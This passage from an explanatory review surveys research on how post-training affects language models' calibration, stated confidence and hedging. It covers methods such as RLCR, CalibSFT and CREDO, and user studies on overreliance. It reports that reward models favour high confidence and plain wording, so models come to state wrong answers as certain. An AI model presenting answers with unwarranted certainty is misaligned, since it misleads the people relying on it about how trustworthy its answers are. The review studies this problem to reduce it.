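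Contradictions of this kind are visible in a single answer, and some evidence suggests that they change behavior. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely on a model more, even when its answer was wrong, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this overreliance. Readers have to notice the inconsistencies for this to happen. Clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and also increased it on right ones. These findings suggest that people can use inconsistency when an interface shows it to them, but they concern contradictions within one explanation, so they don't show how people would react to two separate replies with different dates.

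### Training for informative disagreement

Developers can also change the training so that disagreement tracks errors more closely. The method that Yu and colleagues propose adds a second reward to the usual one for correctness. A right answer earns more if it agrees with the model's other answers to the same question, and a wrong answer earns more if it disagrees with them. Suppose that the bridge opened in 1887 and the model gives eight answers during training:

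| Answer | Correctness reward | Agrees with | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 (three times) | 1 | 2 of the other 7 | 0.29 |
| 1878 (four times) | 0 | 3 of the other 7 | 0.57 |
| 1889 (once) | 0 | none of the other 7 | 1.00 |

Ordinary RLVR would give all five wrong answers the same reward. With the extra reward, 1878 scores lower than 1889, so training pushes against settling on one wrong year.

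The extra reward can also work against accuracy, because a model that is nearly always wrong could collect it by giving a different wrong answer every time. The researchers therefore keep the correctness reward and gradually raise the weight of the extra one from below that of correctness to above it. The two rewards can still conflict. In this example, if the extra reward had a weight above 1.4, the single wrong answer of 1889 would earn more than any of the right ones.

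The table compares ordinary RLVR with the new method and shows both the benefit and the drawback. Accuracy is for HotpotQA only, and the other two columns are averages over all four question sets.

| Model | Accuracy, RLVR → new method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30.8% → 27.0% | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| Qwen | 25.5% → 24.4% | 0.26 → 0.11 | 0.78 → 0.87 |
| Mistral | 30.7% → 29.8% | 0.21 → 0.13 | 0.75 → 0.80 |

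The ranking also improved on the three sets that the models had not trained on, so the models had not simply memorized which questions to vary their answers on. But computing the reward requires the right answers, so training may have given the models new information about where they tend to fail. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that earlier post-training had removed that information.

Li and colleagues tried a simpler approach. They fine-tuned models on several answers to each question that had the same meaning but different wording, then used DPO to favor varied sets of answers over repetitive ones. The training data contained no examples of disagreement about facts, but they report that answers came to differ in meaning mainly on questions the model got wrong. If a model is sure of a date, it gives the same date when the wording varies, but if it is unsure, a new wording may lead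 it to give a different one.

Both stages of the new training together modestly raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, from 0.71 to 0.76 on average across three models and three sets of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no special attention to variety, raised it to 0.74, so about half of the improvement did not depend on encouraging variety. The two stages together beat ordinary fine-tuning in all nine comparisons, though in two of them by less than 0.01.

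The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer widens, so training keeps pushing them apart. Huang and colleagues changed DPO so that it stops rewarding a wider gap beyond a certain limit, which is lower for questions on which the reference model was unsure. Among answers with at least 95% probability, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.54 before DPO, 0.51 after ordinary DPO and 0.66 after the limited version. The low starting value suggests that ordinary DPO had little information to remove in that group.

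The limit matters mostly in long training runs. After eight passes through the preference data, it reduced confident errors by 35%, from 2,409 to 1,559. After a single pass, it reduced them by 2.4%, because few of the gaps had grown wide enough to reach the limit.

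## Confidence stated as a number

If ten replies all give 1887, the leaflet writer can still ask the chatbot how likely that year is to be right. If the probability it stated included the information about uncertainty that sharpening had hidden in the replies, she could recover that information by asking, and the fourth premise of the argument would fail.

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer followed by its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Researchers also use scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and some have the model discuss its uncertainty first. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models write their reasoning, then the answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and finally the number. If a model had never learned this format, they added the start of a sentence about confidence after its answer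 and had the model complete the sentence with a number.

The stated confidence and the answer come from different probability distributions. The model first assigns probabilities to years. Once it has written 1887, it assigns probabilities to the confidence figures it could write next, and these need not match the first set. A model that gave 1887 a probability of 55% might then have an 80% chance of writing "95%", because high numbers were common in its training text or earned higher rewards.

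The stated number can also be more useful than the token probability when the two differ. The model states the number after its chain of thought, so the number can reflect a doubt that came up there, such as a source that gives 1878, even when the token "1887" has a probability close to one. A common misconception may have a high probability because many people have written it down, but a model could still give it a low number if it had learned in training that such answers are often wrong.

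### Numbers against probabilities

The main early objection to the second premise relied on this difference. Damani and colleagues summarize a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues as finding that, in models trained with RLHF, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' probabilities. Sharpening might then make the probabilities less well calibrated without leaving ordinary users worse off, since they could still get the information by asking the model how confident it is.

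Later work has found the opposite in some cases. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on questions about supplied paragraphs and compared its stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on mathematics problems. They tested Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, before and after training it further with RLVR.

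| Model | Signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR | Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B as released | Stated confidence | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B after further RLVR | Stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In all three cases, the probabilities ranked answers much better than the stated numbers did. Tian and colleagues were right that one signal can keep information that another has lost, but which signal keeps it depends on the model and the task. This matters a great deal to the leaflet writer, who can ask for a number but can't see the probabilities.

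Despite these results, stated confidence has some value, since it ranked answers clearly better than chance in Del and colleagues' three reasoning models. It is unclear whether RLVR caused the poor ranking in Qwen2.5-7B, because the base model's AUROC was only 0.54.

Asking for a number may also affect the answer itself. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B solved 49.0% of the problems when asked only for a solution and 46.4% when also asked for a confidence figure. After RLVR, the rates were 60.4% and 57.4%.

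### Reward models that favor high numbers

Preference training can teach a model to overstate its confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favor high confidence scores regardless of the quality of the response. It used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with one response labeled as preferred and the other as rejected.

Researchers made two copies of each rejected response, adding a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward model ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,598 times and the low-confidence copy higher 374 times. The copies were otherwise identical, so quality can't explain the difference.

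They then gave the rejected responses high confidence scores and the preferred responses low ones. ArmoRM favored the rejected response in 59% of pairs, up from 8% without confidence scores. The bias was weaker in a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model. It favored the high-confidence copy of a rejected response 1,755 times and the low-confidence copy 1,222 times.

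Leng and colleagues tested whether the bias passes to the language model by training Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. They tested each model on six sets of questions, with and without a chain of thought, for a total of 12 tests per model. Calibration error rose in 8 of the 12 tests for Mistral but fell in 9 of 12 for Llama, so only the Mistral results support their conclusion that ordinary PPO made calibration worse.

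One likely reason for the mixed result is that the training prompts did not ask for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias had little chance to affect training. When the researchers asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, the AUROC of Llama's stated confidence ended below its starting value in 11 of 12 tests. On school science questions answered directly, it fell from 0.61 to 0.50 while accuracy rose from 87% to 90%. In three tests the AUROC was exactly 0.5, as it would be if every answer came with the same confidence score.

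This is better evidence for the second premise than a rise in overconfidence would be. But the loss was small in most tests. The AUROC started between 0.51 and 0.65, so there was little information to lose.

Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model by training it to favor high confidence scores on preferred responses and low ones on rejected responses. Compared with ordinary PPO, this lowered Llama's calibration error in 11 of 12 tests but raised the AUROC in only 5. The correction mostly made the confidence scores less inflated, without making them much more useful for identifying errors.

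Rewarding a model for confidence does not always measurably change its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language, and found no statistically significant change in the calibration of its answer probabilities.

### Confidence during RLVR

Ordinary RLVR does not reward the stated confidence. If a program checks only the final answer, the same answer gets the same reward whether the model states 99% or 60% confidence, so any change in stated confidence is a side effect of training.

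Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence on a set of competition problems while they trained it with GRPO. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. These figures almost certainly come from token probabilities, not stated numbers, because the overconfidence measure reported with them rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and the results table lists exactly those values for token probabilities. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

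It is also unclear how they turned token probabilities into these averages. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so a 500-token solution with every token at 99% would have a confidence below 0.01. They probably used some kind of average, or only the tokens of the final answer.

The falling variance matters more than the rising average. If every confidence figure went up by ten points, anyone who knew this could subtract ten. But when the figures bunch together, there is less difference between them to use. If a share p of the answers is right, the average confidence of right answers can exceed that of wrong ones by at most

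σ / √(p(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation of the confidence, the square root of its variance. Accuracy on these problems rose from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the largest possible gap fell from about 17 percentage points to about 6.

A reader who sees the exact probabilities can still rank answers when the probabilities are bunched in a narrow range, and the AUROC of those probabilities fell only from 0.80 to 0.75 across all the mathematics tests. Bunching does more damage to stated confidence, because models tend to use a few round numbers. If a model writes only multiples of 5%, it will state 100% for answers it would otherwise rate at 98% and 99%.

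It is uncertain, though, whether RLVR usually makes stated confidence worse at ranking answers. Two studies from September 2026 also trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of mathematics problems with ordinary correctness rewards: *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics.

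| Study | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The ranking got worse in one study, stayed about the same in another and improved in the third. The studies used different prompts and test sets, and Fan and colleagues give a margin of 0.06 on their higher figure. All three found that the model was still overconfident after training, so the evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for lost information.

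### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the number counts. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The first term rewards being right, and the second is the Brier penalty for a number far from the outcome. Here is what a model earns if its answer has a 70% chance of being right:

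| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Stating 70% earns the most. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

p(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the best number is always the true chance of being right. The best possible reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

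Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by naming an absurd year for the bridge and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would recreate the problem. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn an average of −0.31 even with accurate confidence, while an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0 if the model stated 0% confidence.

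Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including mathematics, science and factual questions.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
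|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also improved the ranking on both groups of questions. In a separate run on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR, and accuracy was almost identical.

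The researchers write in their summary that ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) hurts calibration, but this was true only on datasets the model had not trained on. On HotpotQA, which it had trained on, RLVR reduced calibration error because accuracy caught up with the model's high confidence.

Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the analysis of its doubts that the model writes before giving a number. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR model to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113, so a company could save money by accepting slightly worse calibration.

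The calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar sets is still large, and the numbers could contradict each other. Only one year can be right for the bridge, so the confidence a model gives to different years in different replies should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, though by less than the RLVR model's. The leaflet writer could use this limit as a check. If one reply gave 1887 at 80% and another gave 1878 at 80%, at least one of the numbers would be too high.

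### Numbers that the model rarely gives

The September 2026 studies found that a good reward may not be enough, because in reinforcement learning a model can learn only from what it writes during training. Wang and colleagues sampled stated confidence from three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers still came with high numbers.

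Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" after it 99 times out of 100 and "30%" once. The training pressure towards a number is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. For "30%", that is 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model wrote "30%" half the time, the pressure would be 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.11, which is roughly 25 times as strong. The accurate number gets a higher reward in both cases, but a model that hardly ever writes it learns very slowly to write it more often.

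The reward also does more to correct general overconfidence than to teach the model which answers are more reliable. In the leaflet writer's earlier list, half of the answers were 95% reliable and half were 65% reliable. With the formula above, a model that gives 99% to all of them earns an average of 0.604. Giving 80% to all of them raises this to 0.640, and giving each half its true figure raises it only to 0.663. A model can therefore earn most of the available reward by giving every answer the same number, which doesn't help the writer decide which dates to check.

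When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell, but they report that the AUROC did not rise during training. Their final results on mathematics, however, show an AUROC of 0.82 for the trained model, compared with 0.72 for the starting model. The model's stated confidence still responded weakly to difficulty, falling by only 10% on average between an easier and a harder set of problems, while its accuracy fell by 39%.

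Fan and colleagues also found that stated confidence clustered on a few values, and that right and wrong answers often had the same value. They measured the clustering with an effective number of values, 1/Σp², where p is the share of answers with a given confidence value. If half the answers had 95% confidence, a quarter had 90% and a quarter had 100%, the effective number would be 2.7. The effective number stayed below ten for all the trained models that wrote their confidence as text, including those trained with RLCR.

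Some of the missing information is still in the model's probabilities when it chooses the number. Suppose that after the school's date, the model would write "90%" with probability 0.9 and "80%" with probability 0.1, an average of 89%. After the mill's date, it would write "90%" with probability 0.6 and "50%" with probability 0.4, an average of 74%. The leaflet writer would probably see "90%" both times. Fan and colleagues calculated this kind of average from the model's probabilities, without retraining. On mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for the model trained with GRPO, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 for the one trained with RLCR.

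Someone without access to the probabilities could ask for the number several times and average the results. Damani and colleagues tried this with an RLCR model by sampling several analyses of the same answer, and its confidence estimates improved only modestly. The method might help more with models without confidence training, since Fan and colleagues found that those models' written numbers left out more information.

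### Other ways to train the number

Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, meant to make the model use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the success rate on that question. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They select equal numbers of responses for each target, so low targets are as common as high ones. The model learns to state its confidence from all the selected responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

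| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: calibration error | AUROC | Other questions: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The two stages together gave the best results. On the other questions, which were mostly factual or about supplied texts, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error but made the ranking worse.

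The confidence scale also limits how well a model can rank its answers. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the RLCR model that expressed confidence in different formats. On mathematics, the AUROC was 0.74 with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with two-decimal probabilities.

Ma and colleagues were more concerned that RLCR might reduce accuracy. They proved that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration during training if the model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. Making right responses more common then raises average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. This doesn't contradict the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best final result, not the steps towards it.

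An alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the solution and the stated confidence separately. It rewards the solution's tokens only for a right answer, and the confidence tokens for being close to the midpoint between the response's own result and its group's success rate. On mathematics, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.13, while RLCR reached 56.5% with an error of 0.14.

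When the researchers asked both models to state their confidence as a number, RLCR was about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary GRPO, which scored 57.4%. GRPO scored 60.4% in the same tests without that request, so comparing RLCR with that figure exaggerates the loss. Fan and colleagues found a loss of 2.4 points on mathematics and 2.8 on programming, while Wang and colleagues found a gain of 1.2 points on mathematics. The effect on accuracy therefore seems small and seems to depend on the details of training.

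Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. In their method, CREDO, the model's vocabulary includes two reserved tokens, H and L, and its confidence is

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

where P is the probability of each token at a fixed point after the answer. The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly without waiting for the model to sample a better number. When each model could leave out the fifth of its mathematics answers with the lowest confidence, 96% of CREDO's remaining answers were right, compared with 94% for DCPO and 91% for both RLCR and GRPO. Part of that lead comes from CREDO's higher accuracy. The leaflet writer could benefit from this signal only if the company that runs the chatbot showed it to her.

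All these methods require knowing which training answers are right. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, 2026) instead train the number to match the disagreement between a model's answers. They sample several answers to each question, measure how much their meanings vary, and convert the result into a probability of error. The conversion requires known answers only for a separate set of questions. After training, the model can give an estimate in one reply that would otherwise require sampling many replies.

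On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with this method had a calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for a model trained on the Brier score. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.82 against 0.83. On school mathematics, which neither model had trained on, the calibration errors were 0.03 and 0.33. But the method trains the stated confidence to reflect disagreement among the model's answers, so if a sharpened model gave the same wrong year on every attempt, the training target would be high confidence in that year.

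### What people do with the numbers

Better numbers help only if people use them to decide which answers to accept. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared replies from GPT-4o mini. Four of the eight replies were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

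Four groups of 48 people each saw a different display. The first had no uncertainty information. The second showed a single stated confidence figure for the whole reply as a bar. The third split the reply into a main claim and supporting or opposing points, each with its own stated confidence figure. The fourth colored individual words by their token probabilities. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people agreed with the model and how often their own final answers were right.

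| Display | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when it was wrong | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One figure per reply | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| One figure per claim | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Colored words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

The word-level display raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, the only significant change. People who saw it agreed about 6 percentage points more often with both right and wrong replies, so they trusted the replies more but were no better at telling which were right. This may be because most words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict, so a largely uncolored reply can look reliable even if the one word that matters is wrong.

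Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. The single figure, which is closest to what the leaflet writer would get by asking, did not significantly change agreement either. It did slightly lower people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale.

People who saw figures for separate claims searched the web on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group with no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the figures let people judge reliability without outside sources. But the answers of people who saw the figures were no more accurate, so the results do not show that the figures were an adequate substitute for checking.

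These results can't show whether people failed to use a good signal or the signal itself was weak. The researchers deliberately kept the model's typical overconfidence, and eight questions are too few to show how well its figures distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The displays also differed in the source of their figures, not just in appearance. Eight questions also gave participants little chance to learn how reliable the numbers were, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct an overconfident AI over 50 trials.

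## Hedging in ordinary words

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once, without asking how confident it is as a number, can judge its uncertainty only from the wording of the answer. Post-training can change that wording without changing how likely the model is to give each answer. It can remove every "I think" from answers the model is unsure of, or add hedges to answers it would give every time.

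Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. Another language model scored how sure each step of the reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. On graduate-level science questions, the original averaged 0.80 and the copy 0.46. The copy wrote more hesitation and self-correction, even though its confidence computed from token probabilities was slightly higher, at 0.79 against 0.74. A model's tone therefore doesn't reliably show whether its answers are spread out or training has sharpened them.

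### What a hedge should match

Hedging is faithful if the wording matches the model's own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this into a score for each claim in an answer:

faithfulness = 1 − |d − c|

Here d is the claim's decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. The model's confidence, c, is the share of 20 new answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't contradict each other, so they count as agreeing, which avoids the false alarm in the earlier BSkyB example.

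If 11 of the 20 new answers about the bridge are compatible with 1887, the confidence is 0.55. A plain statement has a decisiveness of 1, so it scores 0.55. The researchers give "I think" a decisiveness of 0.8 in one of their examples, and with that value "I think it opened in 1887" scores 0.75. A more doubtful phrase could score close to 1.

Wording can instead match accuracy, so that answers with "probably" are right about as often as readers expect from that word. The two standards differ when a model gives a false answer a high probability, because wording faithful to that probability states the error plainly. Sharpening also makes a plain statement more faithful. If it raised the probability of 1887 from 55% to 96%, the faithfulness score would rise from 0.55 to 0.96, even though the wording and the evidence about the bridge had not changed.

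Yona and colleagues give two reasons to prefer faithfulness anyway. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could match its hedges to its accuracy only by hedging every answer equally, which would help nobody. And a model that had absorbed a conspiracy theory from its training text would misrepresent its own state if it expressed doubt about the theory. The second reason won't matter much to the leaflet writer, who wants to know about the bridge, not the model. Faithful hedges help her only to the extent that inconsistency in the model's answers to the same question predicts its errors.

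### Plain answers by default

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known survey of chatbots' wording, but it is dated because it covers models from 2023. It tested nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 prompts, which gave about 125,000 answers. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of the answers included any phrase of doubt or certainty. Prompts that asked for such phrases raised the share to 65%, but six of the nine models then expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt.

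Answers phrased as certain were wrong 47% of the time, a bad record for phrases like "I'm 100% certain". The wording still carried some information, because hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time. Averaged over the prompts, about 20% of answers sounded certain and 14% contained a hedge. These figures imply that, within those two groups, wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.60.

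Yona and colleagues tested GPT and Gemini models on factual questions and found no hedges under a standard prompt, even on questions where a model's repeated answers often disagreed. They averaged the faithfulness scores so that every level of confidence counted equally, which makes the average confidence 0.5. The faithfulness of a plain answer equals the model's confidence in it, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. The tested models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the models were told to hedge if uncertain, only Gemini Ultra scored above 0.60, and it reached 0.70 on one of the two question sets.

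Asking for hedges sometimes changed the answer too. Under the standard prompt, one model gave Harold Pinter as the screenwriter of the film *The Dress*. When the prompt asked for hedges and included examples, its answer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam". So the leaflet writer couldn't assume that a hedge she asked for applied to the year she had been given earlier.

### Why training removes hedges

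Base models learn from text in which the people answering questions often hedge. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted phrases in the Stack Exchange question-and-answer posts of a widely used training collection. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 104 times per million words in answers and 280 times in questions, where people write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error".

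Zhou and colleagues similarly found that the base version of GPT-3 and a version with supervised fine-tuning both wrote more hedges than phrases of certainty. A version with RLHF did the opposite. The base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 differed in the same way, although that comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the fine-tuning before it.

They then had an open reward model score short openings, such as "I think it's", as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82, and hedges −1.86. The replies differed only in their wording, so the quality of the answer can't explain the gap. This reward model scored plain openings above phrases of certainty, whereas the reward models in the previous section gave higher scores to high confidence numbers.

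The human preferences used to train such reward models showed a much weaker tendency against hedging. In the reward model's training data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, but hedged answers could also have been worse, since writers may hedge more when they know less. To settle this, researchers would have to show raters the same answer with and without the hedge. Whatever the cause, the reward model may amplify a small tendency in its data, and training then applies the larger tendency to every answer.

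### How readers take a missing hedge

Losing hedges can mislead people as well as leave them without information, because they read a plain statement as a sign of certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with the first words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin. Each person saw 106 questions and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty and just as often when it was a plain statement, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

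The participants got no feedback in this version of the task, though the researchers also ran a game with feedback. The participants never saw the rest of Marvin's reply, and looking something up "later" took no effort. The result is good evidence of how people understand these phrases, but weaker evidence of how often the leaflet writer would go to the archive.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied something closer to a real decision. They had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without an AI system's replies. When the system hedged in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

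Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. This is plausible, but a significant result for one kind of hedge and a non-significant result for the other don't by themselves show that the two differ. Still, first-person hedges had a larger effect here than the single confidence figure in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. That experiment also used medical questions, and the figure did not significantly change how often people agreed with the model.

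### Why more hedging in Japanese didn't help

The effect of a hedge also depends on how common hedges are in the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts contained examples of both certain and uncertain phrasing. GPT-4o largely followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty. Strong certainty made up 80% of its phrases in Mandarin, compared with 42% in English.

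The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Each person saw 30 questions in each language with the opening words of a reply, as in the test with Marvin. The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it, and estimates how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o phrased it as certain.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
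|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The model hedges more in Japanese, but that doesn't necessarily make Japanese speakers safer. The same people who looked up an answer after a hedge in English were more likely to rely on it after a hedge in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues suggest that because Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", readers take them less seriously as signs of doubt.

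The last row of the table counts only strongly worded answers, which are more common in some languages than others, so it doesn't measure the total risk in each language. It also combines error rates on one set of questions with people's choices on another. The direct comparison within bilingual speakers is stronger evidence. English speakers relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time here and nearly 90% in the earlier study, although the tasks were very similar.

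### Hedges in newer models

Newer models can hedge more usefully when asked, but their wording is still a weaker signal than a stated number. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on human ratings to turn an answer's wording into a confidence score. They used it to measure how well wording ranked right answers above wrong ones on three sets of factual questions. All figures are AUROC.

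| Model | Signal | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Wording, with no instruction | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| | Wording, when told to hedge if unsure | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Repeated answers | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Wording, with no instruction | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| | Wording, when told to hedge if unsure | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
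| | Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| | Repeated answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Telling a model to hedge improved the ranking in all six comparisons. The leaflet writer could easily add such an instruction to her question, though asking for a number worked better in most of these tests. GPT-5 mini's high figures on SimpleQA partly reflect refusals, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence.

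A model might also use each hedge for a consistent level of confidence, even if that level differs from the word's usual meaning. If it used "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 80%, anyone who learned this could interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it, again measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers.

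The models' confidence varied little from phrase to phrase. For GPT-5, the standard deviation across phrases was 16% of the average, or about 11 points if the average was 70%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was only 8% of the average. In most models, the order of the phrases by confidence was fairly stable across question sets, but largely because the plain statement counted as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed the same for the small Qwen3-1.7B. With most of these models, then, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses.

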